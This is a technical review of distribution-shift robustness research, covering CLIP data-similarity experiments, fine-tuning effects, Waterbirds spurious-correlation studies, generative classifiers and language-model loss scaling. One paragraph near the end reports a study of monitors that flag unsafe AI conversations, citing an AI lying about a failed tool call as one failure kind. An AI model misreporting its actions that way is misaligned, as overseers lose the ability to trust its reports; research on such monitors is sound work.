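CLIP might do well on sketches because it can apply what it learned from photographs, or because its training set contains many sketches. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested the second explanation using pictures from LAION. LAION contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the test sketches that had nothing similar in the training data, and up to 69% of those that had a near-duplicate.

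The researchers started with about 200 million LAION pictures, after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar than that, so the remaining web pictures were no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's were. They measured similarity with the vectors of an existing CLIP model. They then trained a new CLIP model from scratch on each reduced set.

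| Training data | Pictures removed | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without pictures close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without pictures close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without pictures close to any of six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

A classifier trained only on ImageNet with 68% accuracy would be expected to get about 14% on the sketches. Removing very similar pictures from CLIP's training data reduced its lead over that score from about 36 points to about 31, so those pictures explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

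The experiment did not show what CLIP had learned from the remaining sketches. Deleting a sketch of a dog because it resembled a test picture still left sketches of cats and chairs, which could teach the model what sketches look like in general. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out that removing all images in a given style would require a classifier that could recognise that style.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built such a classifier in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand as natural, rendition (such as a sketch, painting or graphic) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on some of the LAION labels and accepted only high-confidence classifications, with 98% precision on held-out pictures. The classifiers identified 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions, and about two thirds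 of the collection was left out as ambiguous.

The classifiers also confirmed the gap in the 2023 experiment. At least 7.9% of the web pictures were renditions before the largest removal, and at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were renditions after it.

The 2024 study then trained CLIP on different mixtures of 57 million pictures. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which the researchers removed pictures of the wrong kind.

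| Training pictures (57 million in total) | Natural test pictures (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing less than a quarter of the natural pictures with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural pictures by less than one point. The total number of pictures stayed the same, so the gain came from the kind of data. The researchers left ambiguous pictures out of the mixtures, so those pictures don't explain the gain either.

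Training on more natural pictures did not close the gap in accuracy on renditions. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million pictures. On most rendition tests, models trained only on natural pictures got about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally large random selections, and this ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew. Natural pictures helped somewhat, since models with more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, but adding a few renditions improved accuracy more than adding a much larger number of natural pictures.

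This answers the question left open in 2023, at least for renditions. CLIP did well on sketches and paintings largely because its training data included them, so these tests were no longer out-of-distribution for it.

Training on drawings and other non-natural images doesn't explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, which contain unfamiliar photographs instead of drawings, models trained only on natural pictures had the same effective robustness as models trained on all kinds. Web photographs still gave CLIP an advantage over ImageNet classifiers on these datasets, for reasons the experiments do not identify. The experiments also used only one fairly small image network and one change of style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger models and datasets, but they did not test this.

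In the 2023 study, researchers also removed the half of the 200 million web pictures that was least similar to the pictures in six tests, and CLIP's accuracy on those tests stayed roughly the same. Half the data was therefore enough for those tests, but choosing it required having the test pictures in advance, which is rarely possible for a shift that has not happened yet.

### How much pretraining a wildlife classifier needs

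Pretraining on broad data, then fine-tuning on a specific task, is more common than zero-shot classification. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen et al., 2023) examined which properties of the pretraining data affect robustness after fine-tuning. The study used iWildCam, the camera-trap task in which networks pretrained on ImageNet had more effective robustness than networks trained from scratch. The networks identify 182 animal species in photographs, and scores are averaged over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

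The number of pretraining images had the largest effect on robustness, but 25,000 were enough to make the networks much more robust. That is about a fifth of the 129,000 images in the wildlife training set. Networks pretrained on only 5,000 images were about as robust as networks with no pretraining.

Less detailed labels reduced robustness, but only gradually. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones lowered effective robustness slightly, and merging them further into 37 made little further difference. Even with five very broad classes, the networks were clearly more robust than networks trained from scratch.

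Other kinds of variety made no measurable difference. With the total fixed at 60,000 pictures, using four times as many classes was no better than using four times as many pictures per class. Pretraining on pictures of objects gave about the same effective robustness as pretraining on pictures of animals, even though the final task contained only animals. This suggests the networks learned general visual features rather than knowledge about particular animals.

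Natural-looking pictures still helped more. Abstract computer-generated fractals gave much less robustness than photographs, even when there were ten times as many fractals. Realistic pictures from an image generator narrowed the gap.

Ramanujan and colleagues therefore name data quantity as the main factor, while Fang and colleagues name the kind of data. The two findings are compatible because the extra pretraining pictures in the wildlife experiments could teach the networks things that the wildlife training set did not contain. Unlike the extra pictures in the ImageNet subset experiments, they came from a different source than the ID test.

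### Effective robustness fades during fine-tuning

A pretrained network can lose its effective robustness during fine-tuning. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In networks pretrained on large datasets such as JFT, it rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, these networks had none left on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from scratch never had a significant amount.

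Andreassen and colleagues found that larger networks and more pretraining data both produced higher peaks. The benefit of data levelled off for the largest datasets, possibly because the team kept pretraining length fixed.

In these experiments, OOD accuracy kept rising while effective robustness fell, because ID accuracy was rising faster than the line required. The CLIP results show the same thing on ImageNetV2. Andreassen and colleagues give the line for ordinary classifiers as

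logit(ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

Zero-shot CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, for which the line predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2. It scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness was 5.9 points. After adaptation to ImageNet, CLIP scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 75.9% on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts 75.8%. Adaptation removed almost all of the effective robustness but raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 5.8 points.

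Adaptation made CLIP less accurate on several other tests. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A, and by 3.8 on ObjectNet when both versions used ImageNet's class names. ImageNetV2 copies ImageNet's collection procedure, so what the model learned from ImageNet's labels was more useful there than on drawings or oddly placed objects. Whether to fine-tune therefore depends on how similar the fine-tuning data is to the data the model will be used on.

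Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness, without success. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10 while continuing to train it on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 63%, compared with 39% without the continued training, but it kept no more effective robustness than it did without that training, so staying accurate on the pretraining data was not enough. *Interpreting CLIP* reports a milder loss across five natural shifts. Fine-tuned CLIP models had less effective robustness than zero-shot ones but kept a significant amount.

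They also compared zero-shot CLIP with a network pretrained on JFT's labelled images, which they applied to ImageNet by matching the two datasets' classes, without further training. The JFT network was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet but had as much effective robustness as CLIP. This supports the finding that effective robustness doesn't require captions, and suggests that CLIP's came partly from not being fitted to ImageNet.

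### Comparing 36 trained models

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models that laboratories had already released, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They changed colours, covered pictures with semi-transparent geometric patterns, altered objects, and used standard sets of corruptions and renditions. They call these changes attacks, but they did not search for the change that would reduce each model's accuracy most, so the results are better evidence about distribution shift than about adversarial robustness.

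Their measure is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly at first and then gets wrong after the change. They averaged this failure rate over the six kinds of change and fitted it separately to the number of training images and the number of parameters:

failure rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(training images)

failure rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

The paper reports these slopes as reductions of 3.2% for ten times more data and 13.4% for a model ten times larger. The formulas show that these are percentage points, not relative reductions. Ten times more data would lower a failure rate of 30% to 26.8%, and a model ten times larger would lower it to 16.6%.

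These separate fits do not isolate the effects of data and model size, because larger models usually had more training data (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the reduction for ten times the data fell from 3.2 to 0.46 points, while the reduction for ten times the model size was still 12.53 points. A modest difference in size is enough to explain the change. If models with ten times the data also had 1.64 times as many parameters, size would account for 12.53 × log₁₀(1.64), or about 2.7, of the original 3.2 points.

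This comparison is observational. Different laboratories trained the models with different designs, data and methods, and newer models may have benefited from other improvements that coincided with larger size. The fit therefore can't show that enlarging a given model would lower its failure rate by 12.5 points. It also doesn't adjust for ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't measure effective robustness. The result is therefore compatible with the CNS-Bench finding that larger classifiers did slightly worse than their ID accuracy predicted.

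Individual models show how much the data and training method can matter. The largest version of DINOv2, which learned without labels from 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. SigLIP2, a contrastive model of almost the same size, came close with about 155 times as many training images. Many CLIP models failed more often than the amount of their training data would predict, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to poorly filtered web data. But for a given CLIP design, more training data almost always helped.

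Targeted training also made a small network much more robust to one kind of change. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters, for three passes through ImageNet with geometric patterns added to half of the images. On images with these patterns, it came close to human accuracy and was among the best models tested. It was also robust to patterns with different shapes, sizes and angles, but not to patterns in new colours. When developers can anticipate and imitate a change, this method takes much less computation than training a larger model on billions of images, but it may not protect against a slightly different change.

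## Waterbirds and other tasks with misleading cues

A spurious correlation, such as the one between cows and grass, can make a classifier fail even when the new pictures contain only familiar things. Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this, because the additional data contain the same misleading pattern.

The standard test of this problem is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so the four combinations of bird and background have very different numbers of images.

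| Group | Training pictures (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,500 | 73% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,060 | 22% |
| Landbird on water | 180 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |

A classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time on data with these proportions, but it would get every picture in the two rare groups wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Another common test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the misleading cue is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

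Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 this way, and it reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but only 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, so they had fitted the rare examples without learning anything from them that worked on new ones.

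### Larger models with extra weight on the rare groups

A natural remedy is to give the rare examples more weight. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that all four groups had equal total weight. One waterbird on land counted about 62 times as much as one landbird on land. They trained models of many sizes this way, including some large enough to fit every training example.

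| Task and model | Worst-group training error (%) | Worst-group test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, best small model | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds, best model with zero training error | 0 | 42.4 |
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA, networks with zero training error | 0 | over 60 |

Average test error fell as the models grew, but the models that did best on the rare groups were too small to fit all the training data.

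The two experiments varied model size in different ways. For CelebA, the researchers widened a 10-layer ResNet up to 96 times. For Waterbirds, they used a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 to turn each picture into a list of features, then trained a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of those features. The larger Waterbirds models therefore had more capacity to fit individual pictures, but no better information about birds.

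Without the extra weighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, about 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA. The weighting helped the small models but did little for the large ones. This makes sense because once a model fits an example almost perfectly, its loss on that example is close to zero, and multiplying the loss by 62 still leaves it close to zero.

### How a large model memorises the exceptions

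A small model that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land. Those pictures are weighted heavily in the training loss, so training moves the model towards features of the bird itself. A large model can instead use the background for the 95% of pictures where that works and memorise irrelevant details unique to each remaining picture. Its training error is then zero, but the memorised details don't help it classify a new waterbird on land.

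A large model could also rely on the bird and memorise only the pictures where the bird is hard to recognise. Sagawa and colleagues explain why training tends not to end there with a simplified linear model. Each example has a label y and a background a, both either +1 or −1, and the two are equal except in the rare groups. The classifier receives

core feature = y + noise with variance σ²_core

misleading cue = a + noise with variance σ²_spu

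and N further features of pure noise. With many noise features, every training example has its own nearly unique pattern, which the classifier can use to memorise it. Increasing N is this model's version of increasing model size.

When N is large enough, many different classifiers fit the training data perfectly. Standard training then converges to the direction of the one with the smallest sum of squared weights w that satisfies

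y × (w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example

The group weights do not appear in this condition, so they do not affect the result. The result depends on how much weight goes into memorising.

A rough calculation shows how this works. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 50 of them exceptions, with a noiseless cue and a core feature whose noise has variance 1. If the classifier puts a weight of 1 on the cue, the 950 ordinary examples already score 1 and need no memorising. Each exception scores −1, so memorisation has to add 2 to reach 1. The sum of squared weights needed to memorise an example is proportional to the square of the amount added, so the 50 exceptions need 50 × 2² = 200 units in total.

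If the classifier puts a weight of 1 on the core feature instead, noise leaves about half of all examples short of the required score, with an average squared shortfall of 1. Memorising them takes about 500 units. Relying on the cue takes fewer, although a classifier that used only the cue would misclassify nearly all the exceptions, while one that used only the core feature would misclassify about 16% of each group.

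The full theorem also covers classifiers that mix the two features, but its conditions are extreme. It requires at least 100 exceptions, at most one exception in every 2,001 examples, a cue almost free of noise and a noisy core feature. Worst-group error is then at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing, if there are enough noise features, but it can be below a quarter with no noise features and unlimited data.

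Exceptions make up 5% of Waterbirds, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But simulations with 3,000 examples and 10% exceptions showed the same pattern. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%.

The effect appeared only when the exceptions were rare and the cue was at least as informative as the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, or when the researchers replaced the cue with noise, the larger models did best. The theory also assumes that models rely on a cue because it is less noisy. In real pictures, they might instead rely on the background because it is simpler to detect than the shape of a bird, and the linear model does not cover that case.

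### Removing data, or fitting it less closely

The same calculation shows why discarding data can help. If we remove 900 of the 950 ordinary examples, memorising the 50 exceptions still takes 200 units. But a model that uses the core feature would need to memorise only about 50 of the remaining 100 examples, which takes about 50 units, so the core feature now requires fewer units.

Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded pictures until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On the reduced CelebA, a large network had 15.1% worst-group error and 11.1% average error, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small network trained on all the data with group weights. Larger models lowered both kinds of error, but only after most of the data had been removed.

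Group DRO, a method used in the 2019 study, can improve worst-group accuracy without discarding data. It trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. With default settings, the ResNet-50 still fitted every training example, and worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. A much stronger penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting everything, raised these to 84.6% and 86.7%. Average accuracy stayed above 93%, with the same network and all the data. Under ordinary training, without group DRO, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3% on Waterbirds, because the network no longer fitted the rare examples even in training.

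These methods need someone to label the groups, which requires knowing the misleading cue. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that balancing classes or groups did about as well as more complicated methods. It also found that group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

Balancing the training data by class alone needs no group labels, but it can remove pictures from a rare group. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) removed landbirds from Waterbirds until the two classes were the same size. This left about 56 of the roughly 180 pictures of landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. In CelebA, the rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so the same procedure kept all of them, and accuracy on them rose.

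Worst-group accuracy also depends on which pictures are kept within each group. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), a random subset of Waterbirds gave 52.3% worst-group accuracy, and a subset with a better mix of groups gave 63.7%. With the same mix, choosing easy examples gave 64.0%, while choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%, which cancelled the benefit of the better mix.

### Studies in which larger models did better

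Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a more favourable conclusion about size. They used ordinary training, without group weights, and varied the depth and width of whole networks. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. Larger pretrained language models also did better on the worst group in MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related. The misleading cue there is the presence of words such as "never". On CelebA, size made little difference. Networks trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse as they grew.

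This conflicts less with the 2020 result than it seems to. In 2020, larger models did worse than small models that did well on the rare groups because of the weighting. With ordinary training, small models don't do well on those groups, so there was no good performance to lose as size increased. When Pham and colleagues repeated the earlier Waterbirds set-up with ordinary training, worst-group error stayed around 50% once the classifier had more than 1,000 features.

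Pretraining probably explains much of the rest. Enlarging the whole pretrained network, unlike adding random combinations of fixed features, can give the classifier better features for recognising birds. In the linear model, this would mean a less noisy core feature and less need to memorise. The flat results for networks trained from scratch fit this explanation, since 4,795 pictures is a small number for learning what birds look like, but neither study tested it directly.

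The gains from size were also small compared with the gains possible with group labels. On Waterbirds, Pham and colleagues report 39.5% worst-group accuracy with their ordinary training, compared with 84.6% for the smaller ResNet-50 trained with group DRO. They recommend larger pretrained models only when the groups are unknown.

LaBonte and colleagues later combined the two approaches by fine-tuning pretrained models of 3.4 million to 101 million parameters with different kinds of class balancing. With a suitable kind, larger models gained up to 12 points of worst-group accuracy when they fitted all the training data, and up to 40 points when they did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable kind, size made no difference or reduced accuracy. They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes. Balancing made larger networks help considerably more on Waterbirds.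 On CelebA, it raised accuracy at every size but did not change the effect of size.

Balancing the classes by showing the smaller one more often could fail in long training runs. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, it helped at first. Worst-group accuracy then collapsed, probably because the networks were trained on the same few rare examples so many times that they memorised them. Larger models therefore helped in these experiments only when the training procedure limited memorisation.

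### What pretraining can and cannot correct

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* argues that pretraining on broader data mostly does not correct a misleading cue, even though the broader data need not contain it. The paper distinguishes two reasons a model may fail under a shift. Pretraining helps with the first, poor extrapolation to inputs unlike any in the training data, such as night scenes after training on daytime ones. It does not help with the second, bias in the training data, which makes the model fail on familiar kinds of input in unfamiliar proportions, as with waterbirds on land.

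The argument starts from a linear classifier with pretrained weights w_init. Suppose that the fine-tuning data never vary in some directions, and call the space in which they do vary W. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, then ends at

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W)

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. The reason is that every update is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it cannot change the weights in a direction where those inputs are always zero. If a feature responds only to street lamps at night, daytime pictures leave its weight exactly as pretraining set it, and that weight determines what happens at night. The background does vary in Waterbirds, so fine-tuning overwrites whatever pretraining had taught the classifier about it.

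The proof assumes that the classifier cannot fit the training data perfectly, so it does not cover large models that memorise the data. Fine-tuning a real network also changes its features, not only the weights on them. The argument for real networks therefore depends on experiments.

In the cleanest of these, the researchers altered ImageNet in four ways. Two of the shifts involved bias, through a colour tint that matched the label only in training and a change in how common each class was. The other two required models to extrapolate to tints absent from training and to upside-down pictures. Pretrained image transformers had almost no effective robustness (accuracy above what their in-distribution accuracy predicts) on the bias shifts, but a substantial amount on the extrapolation shifts.

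The researchers also tested 55 pretrained models after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and had learned from 2 billion captioned pictures. Some of the models had substantial effective robustness on sketches, but on ImageNetV2 the best gained only 1.80 percentage points. The new photographs in ImageNetV2 look much like the old ones, so models have little need to extrapolate, and the lower accuracy may come from harder pictures. However, fine-tuning tends to remove effective robustness. Zero-shot CLIP had more of it on ImageNetV2, so pretraining can produce larger gains than these 55 models showed.

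Pretrained networks did much better on Waterbirds than networks trained from scratch, which seems to contradict the claim that pretraining does nothing about bias. Part of the explanation is that pretraining can raise accuracy on the rare groups by improving the classifier overall, without adding effective robustness. Pretrained models may also learn more from the few training examples that go against the misleading cue, which is a form of extrapolation. The claim is therefore too strong if it refers to worst-group accuracy.

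Pretraining and debiasing can work together. On FMoW, a satellite image dataset, a model has to perform well on images from later years and in every region of the world. Fine-tuning a CLIP model and retraining the final layer on balanced data each improved effective robustness. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and using both gave the best result. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also found that explicitly balancing the groups consistently improved worst-group accuracy.

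In one experiment, the researchers took 32 photographs of women from CelebA and edited a copy of each, changing blond hair to another colour or the reverse. Only hair colour differed within each pair, so no other attribute, such as age or hairstyle, could predict the label. A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 pictures was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, which is about 2,500 times larger. It also kept high average accuracy and worked on men, although the fine-tuning set contained none.

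The small fine-tuning set was enough only because CLIP had already learned from hundreds of millions of pictures. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but much less accurate, even with many more pairs. The experiment is therefore evidence that a large fine-tuning set is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that models can do without large-scale pretraining.

Editing pairs or balancing groups supplies examples that contradict the cue. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need such examples. It trains models such as CLIP to produce representations that do not depend on the background. The method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed above 90% even when every training bird appeared on its usual background. Retraining the last layer fails in that case because there are no birds on unusual backgrounds with which to balance the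 groups. However, the developer still has to know that the background is the problem.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

The classifiers described so far are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of a label given an input, p(y|x). A generative classifier instead estimates the probability of the input given each label, p(x|y), and picks the label with the highest p(x|y) × p(y). Because it has to model the whole image, it cannot stop learning once the background predicts most labels correctly.

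Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. To classify a picture, they added random noise to it, used the model to predict that noise under each possible label, and picked the label with the smallest prediction error. For text, they used a small language model and picked the label that made the text most probable. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, except for Camelyon17, where it gives accuracy on slides from a new hospital. None of the methods had group labels.

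| Task | Ordinary classifier (%) | Best of three debiasing methods (%) | Generative classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers were also more accurate on familiar data in three of the five tasks, but on CivilComments they scored 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for the ordinary classifier. They had effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, meaning they were more accurate on shifted data than the discriminative models' trend would predict from their accuracy on familiar data. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they followed the same trend as the discriminative models, with higher accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

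All the classifiers compared on Waterbirds started from random weights, a severe handicap with only 4,795 pictures, and a pretrained ResNet-50 with group DRO does better than any of them. The generative classifier did, however, use a pretrained component to compress the pictures. Replacing that component with a simple statistical method fitted only to the Waterbirds pictures reduced worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 61.7%, although the same change improved the result on Camelyon17.

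The generative image model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50, so its advantage might have come from size. Li and colleagues therefore trained larger discriminative networks, up to ResNet-152, with many different settings. Accuracy did not improve on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW it improved only between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. ResNet-152 is still several times smaller than the generative model, so these results do not fully rule out size as the explanation on the image tasks. The evidence against size is stronger on CivilComments, where two models of identical size and design, differing only in training objective, scored 35.7% and 61.4% on the worst group.

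Larger generative classifiers did better on FMoW and CivilComments, on both familiar and shifted data. On Camelyon17, a smaller model did significantly better on data from the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large, probably because the larger one overfitted the limited training data.

Generative training helps when the core feature is more consistent than the misleading cue, but it does not always avoid the cue either. Li and colleagues analysed a classical generative method, linear discriminant analysis, which weights each independent feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance. Suppose that the core feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that a cue of ±1 agrees with the label 90% of the time. The core feature then gets a weight of 2/0.0225 = 89 and the cue gets 1.6/0.36 = 4.4, so the cue has little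 effect. If the core feature's standard deviation is 0.6, its weight drops to 5.6, and the classifier gets about 37% of the examples where the cue disagrees with the label wrong. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the generative method did worse than ordinary logistic regression in the noisier case.

Classifying with diffusion models also shifts much of the computation from training to use. Each model took about three days to train on one graphics processor. Classifying a single Waterbirds picture then took 200 passes through the network, 100 for each label, whereas a ResNet-50 needs one pass through a far smaller network. Li and colleagues consider this too much computation for practical use at present.

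## Language models on unfamiliar text and questions

Researchers who use Waterbirds know exactly which combinations of bird and background are rare in training, but they seldom know as much about a large language model's training data. That data may run to trillions of words of web pages, books and code, and many developers do not publish it, so a question that looks new may closely resemble something in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, warns that a model can look robust because of this resemblance and still fail when the user's goals or the form of the interaction change. Language models also face shifts that have no close counterpart in photographs, such as new laws, new software interfaces and inputs much longer than those in training.

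### Finding text that a model has not seen

Some researchers fine-tune a model on a single dataset, then count that dataset as in-distribution and all others as out-of-distribution. This ignores whatever pretraining contained. Others compare a model's losses on many collections of text without deciding which are unfamiliar, or change the prompt and check whether the answer gets worse. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a way to look for the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text by tracking how a model's internal representations change as inputs move across it.

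The strictest approach is to train models on controlled data that lack the material in the test. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) did this with abstract rules that apply to any tokens. In some training sets, particular tokens always played the same role, so a model could memorise the tokens instead of learning the rule. The test reversed these roles. Models trained with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed when the roles had been fully predictable, but models trained with a larger vocabulary passed however predictable the roles had been. A more varied training set therefore prevented the models from relying on a misleading cue.

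In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues trained classifiers to flag unsafe conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of the training data, such as lying about a failed tool call. They built the classifiers on models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones caught more of these failures. Adding more varied failures to the training data helped with only some of the kinds still left out. But the smallest classifier, combined with a detector for conversations unlike the training data, matched or beat the largest one.

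### Loss-to-loss scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how loss on general text relates to loss on specific tasks, such as science questions. For the tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer, given the question. This loss can improve long before accuracy does. One model never beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, but its loss still followed a smooth curve.

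A loss-to-loss scaling law is a formula for that curve:

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on two datasets. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that any amount of scaling could reach on those datasets with a given kind of training text. K and κ are fitted constants.

Suppose that K = 1.5, κ = 1.2, E_x = 2 and E_y = 2.5. A model with a loss of 3.0 on general text then has a predicted task loss of 4.0. If a larger model lowers the general-text loss to 2.6, the predicted task loss falls to about 3.3. A smaller model that reached 2.6 by training on more text would have the same predicted task loss. In this example, size helps only by moving the model along the curve, just as a better image classifier can move along the accuracy line without gaining effective robustness.

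Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, from a much smaller number of separately trained models. They collected 200 to 800 checkpoints for each combination of settings, then changed one setting and checked whether the curve changed. Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one text collection shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had a minor effect. So did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text very differently. Model size, the length of text the model could take in and the optimiser settings had almost no effect.

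The table shows results for Llama models, each trained on about 8 billion tokens from one of three collections. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, C4 is a broader web collection, and the Pile combines text from many kinds of sources. MMLU, one of the five tasks in the average, consists of exam questions from many subjects.

| Training text | Parameters (millions) | Average loss on general text | Average loss on five tasks | Loss on MMLU |
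|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 417 | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 365 | 3.67 | 4.36 | 3.52 |
| C4 | 417 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | 365 | 3.67 | 4.92 | 5.56 |
| The Pile (without copyrighted text) | 417 | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| The Pile (without copyrighted text) | 365 | 3.49 | 5.02 | 4.96 |

The larger models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss on general text, but the FineWeb-Edu model's average task loss was 0.74 lower. MMLU accounted for more than four fifths of that difference. The C4 model had the lower loss on two tests of everyday common sense, so FineWeb-Edu was not better training text for every purpose. It may contain more text that resembles exam questions, much as CLIP's training data contained sketches.

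The result is limited as evidence about distribution shift mainly because Mayilvahanan and colleagues had no matched pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets, so they could not tell how unfamiliar each task was to each model. The main models they trained had only about 420 million parameters, although they also included larger published models. They think size is unlikely to start to matter in larger models, but very large models could still depart from the curve.

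### Earlier studies of fine-tuned models

In 2022, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task, which gave them a clear ID dataset. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The ID dataset was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The 15 OOD datasets included questions about news articles, product reviews, film plots and medical papers.

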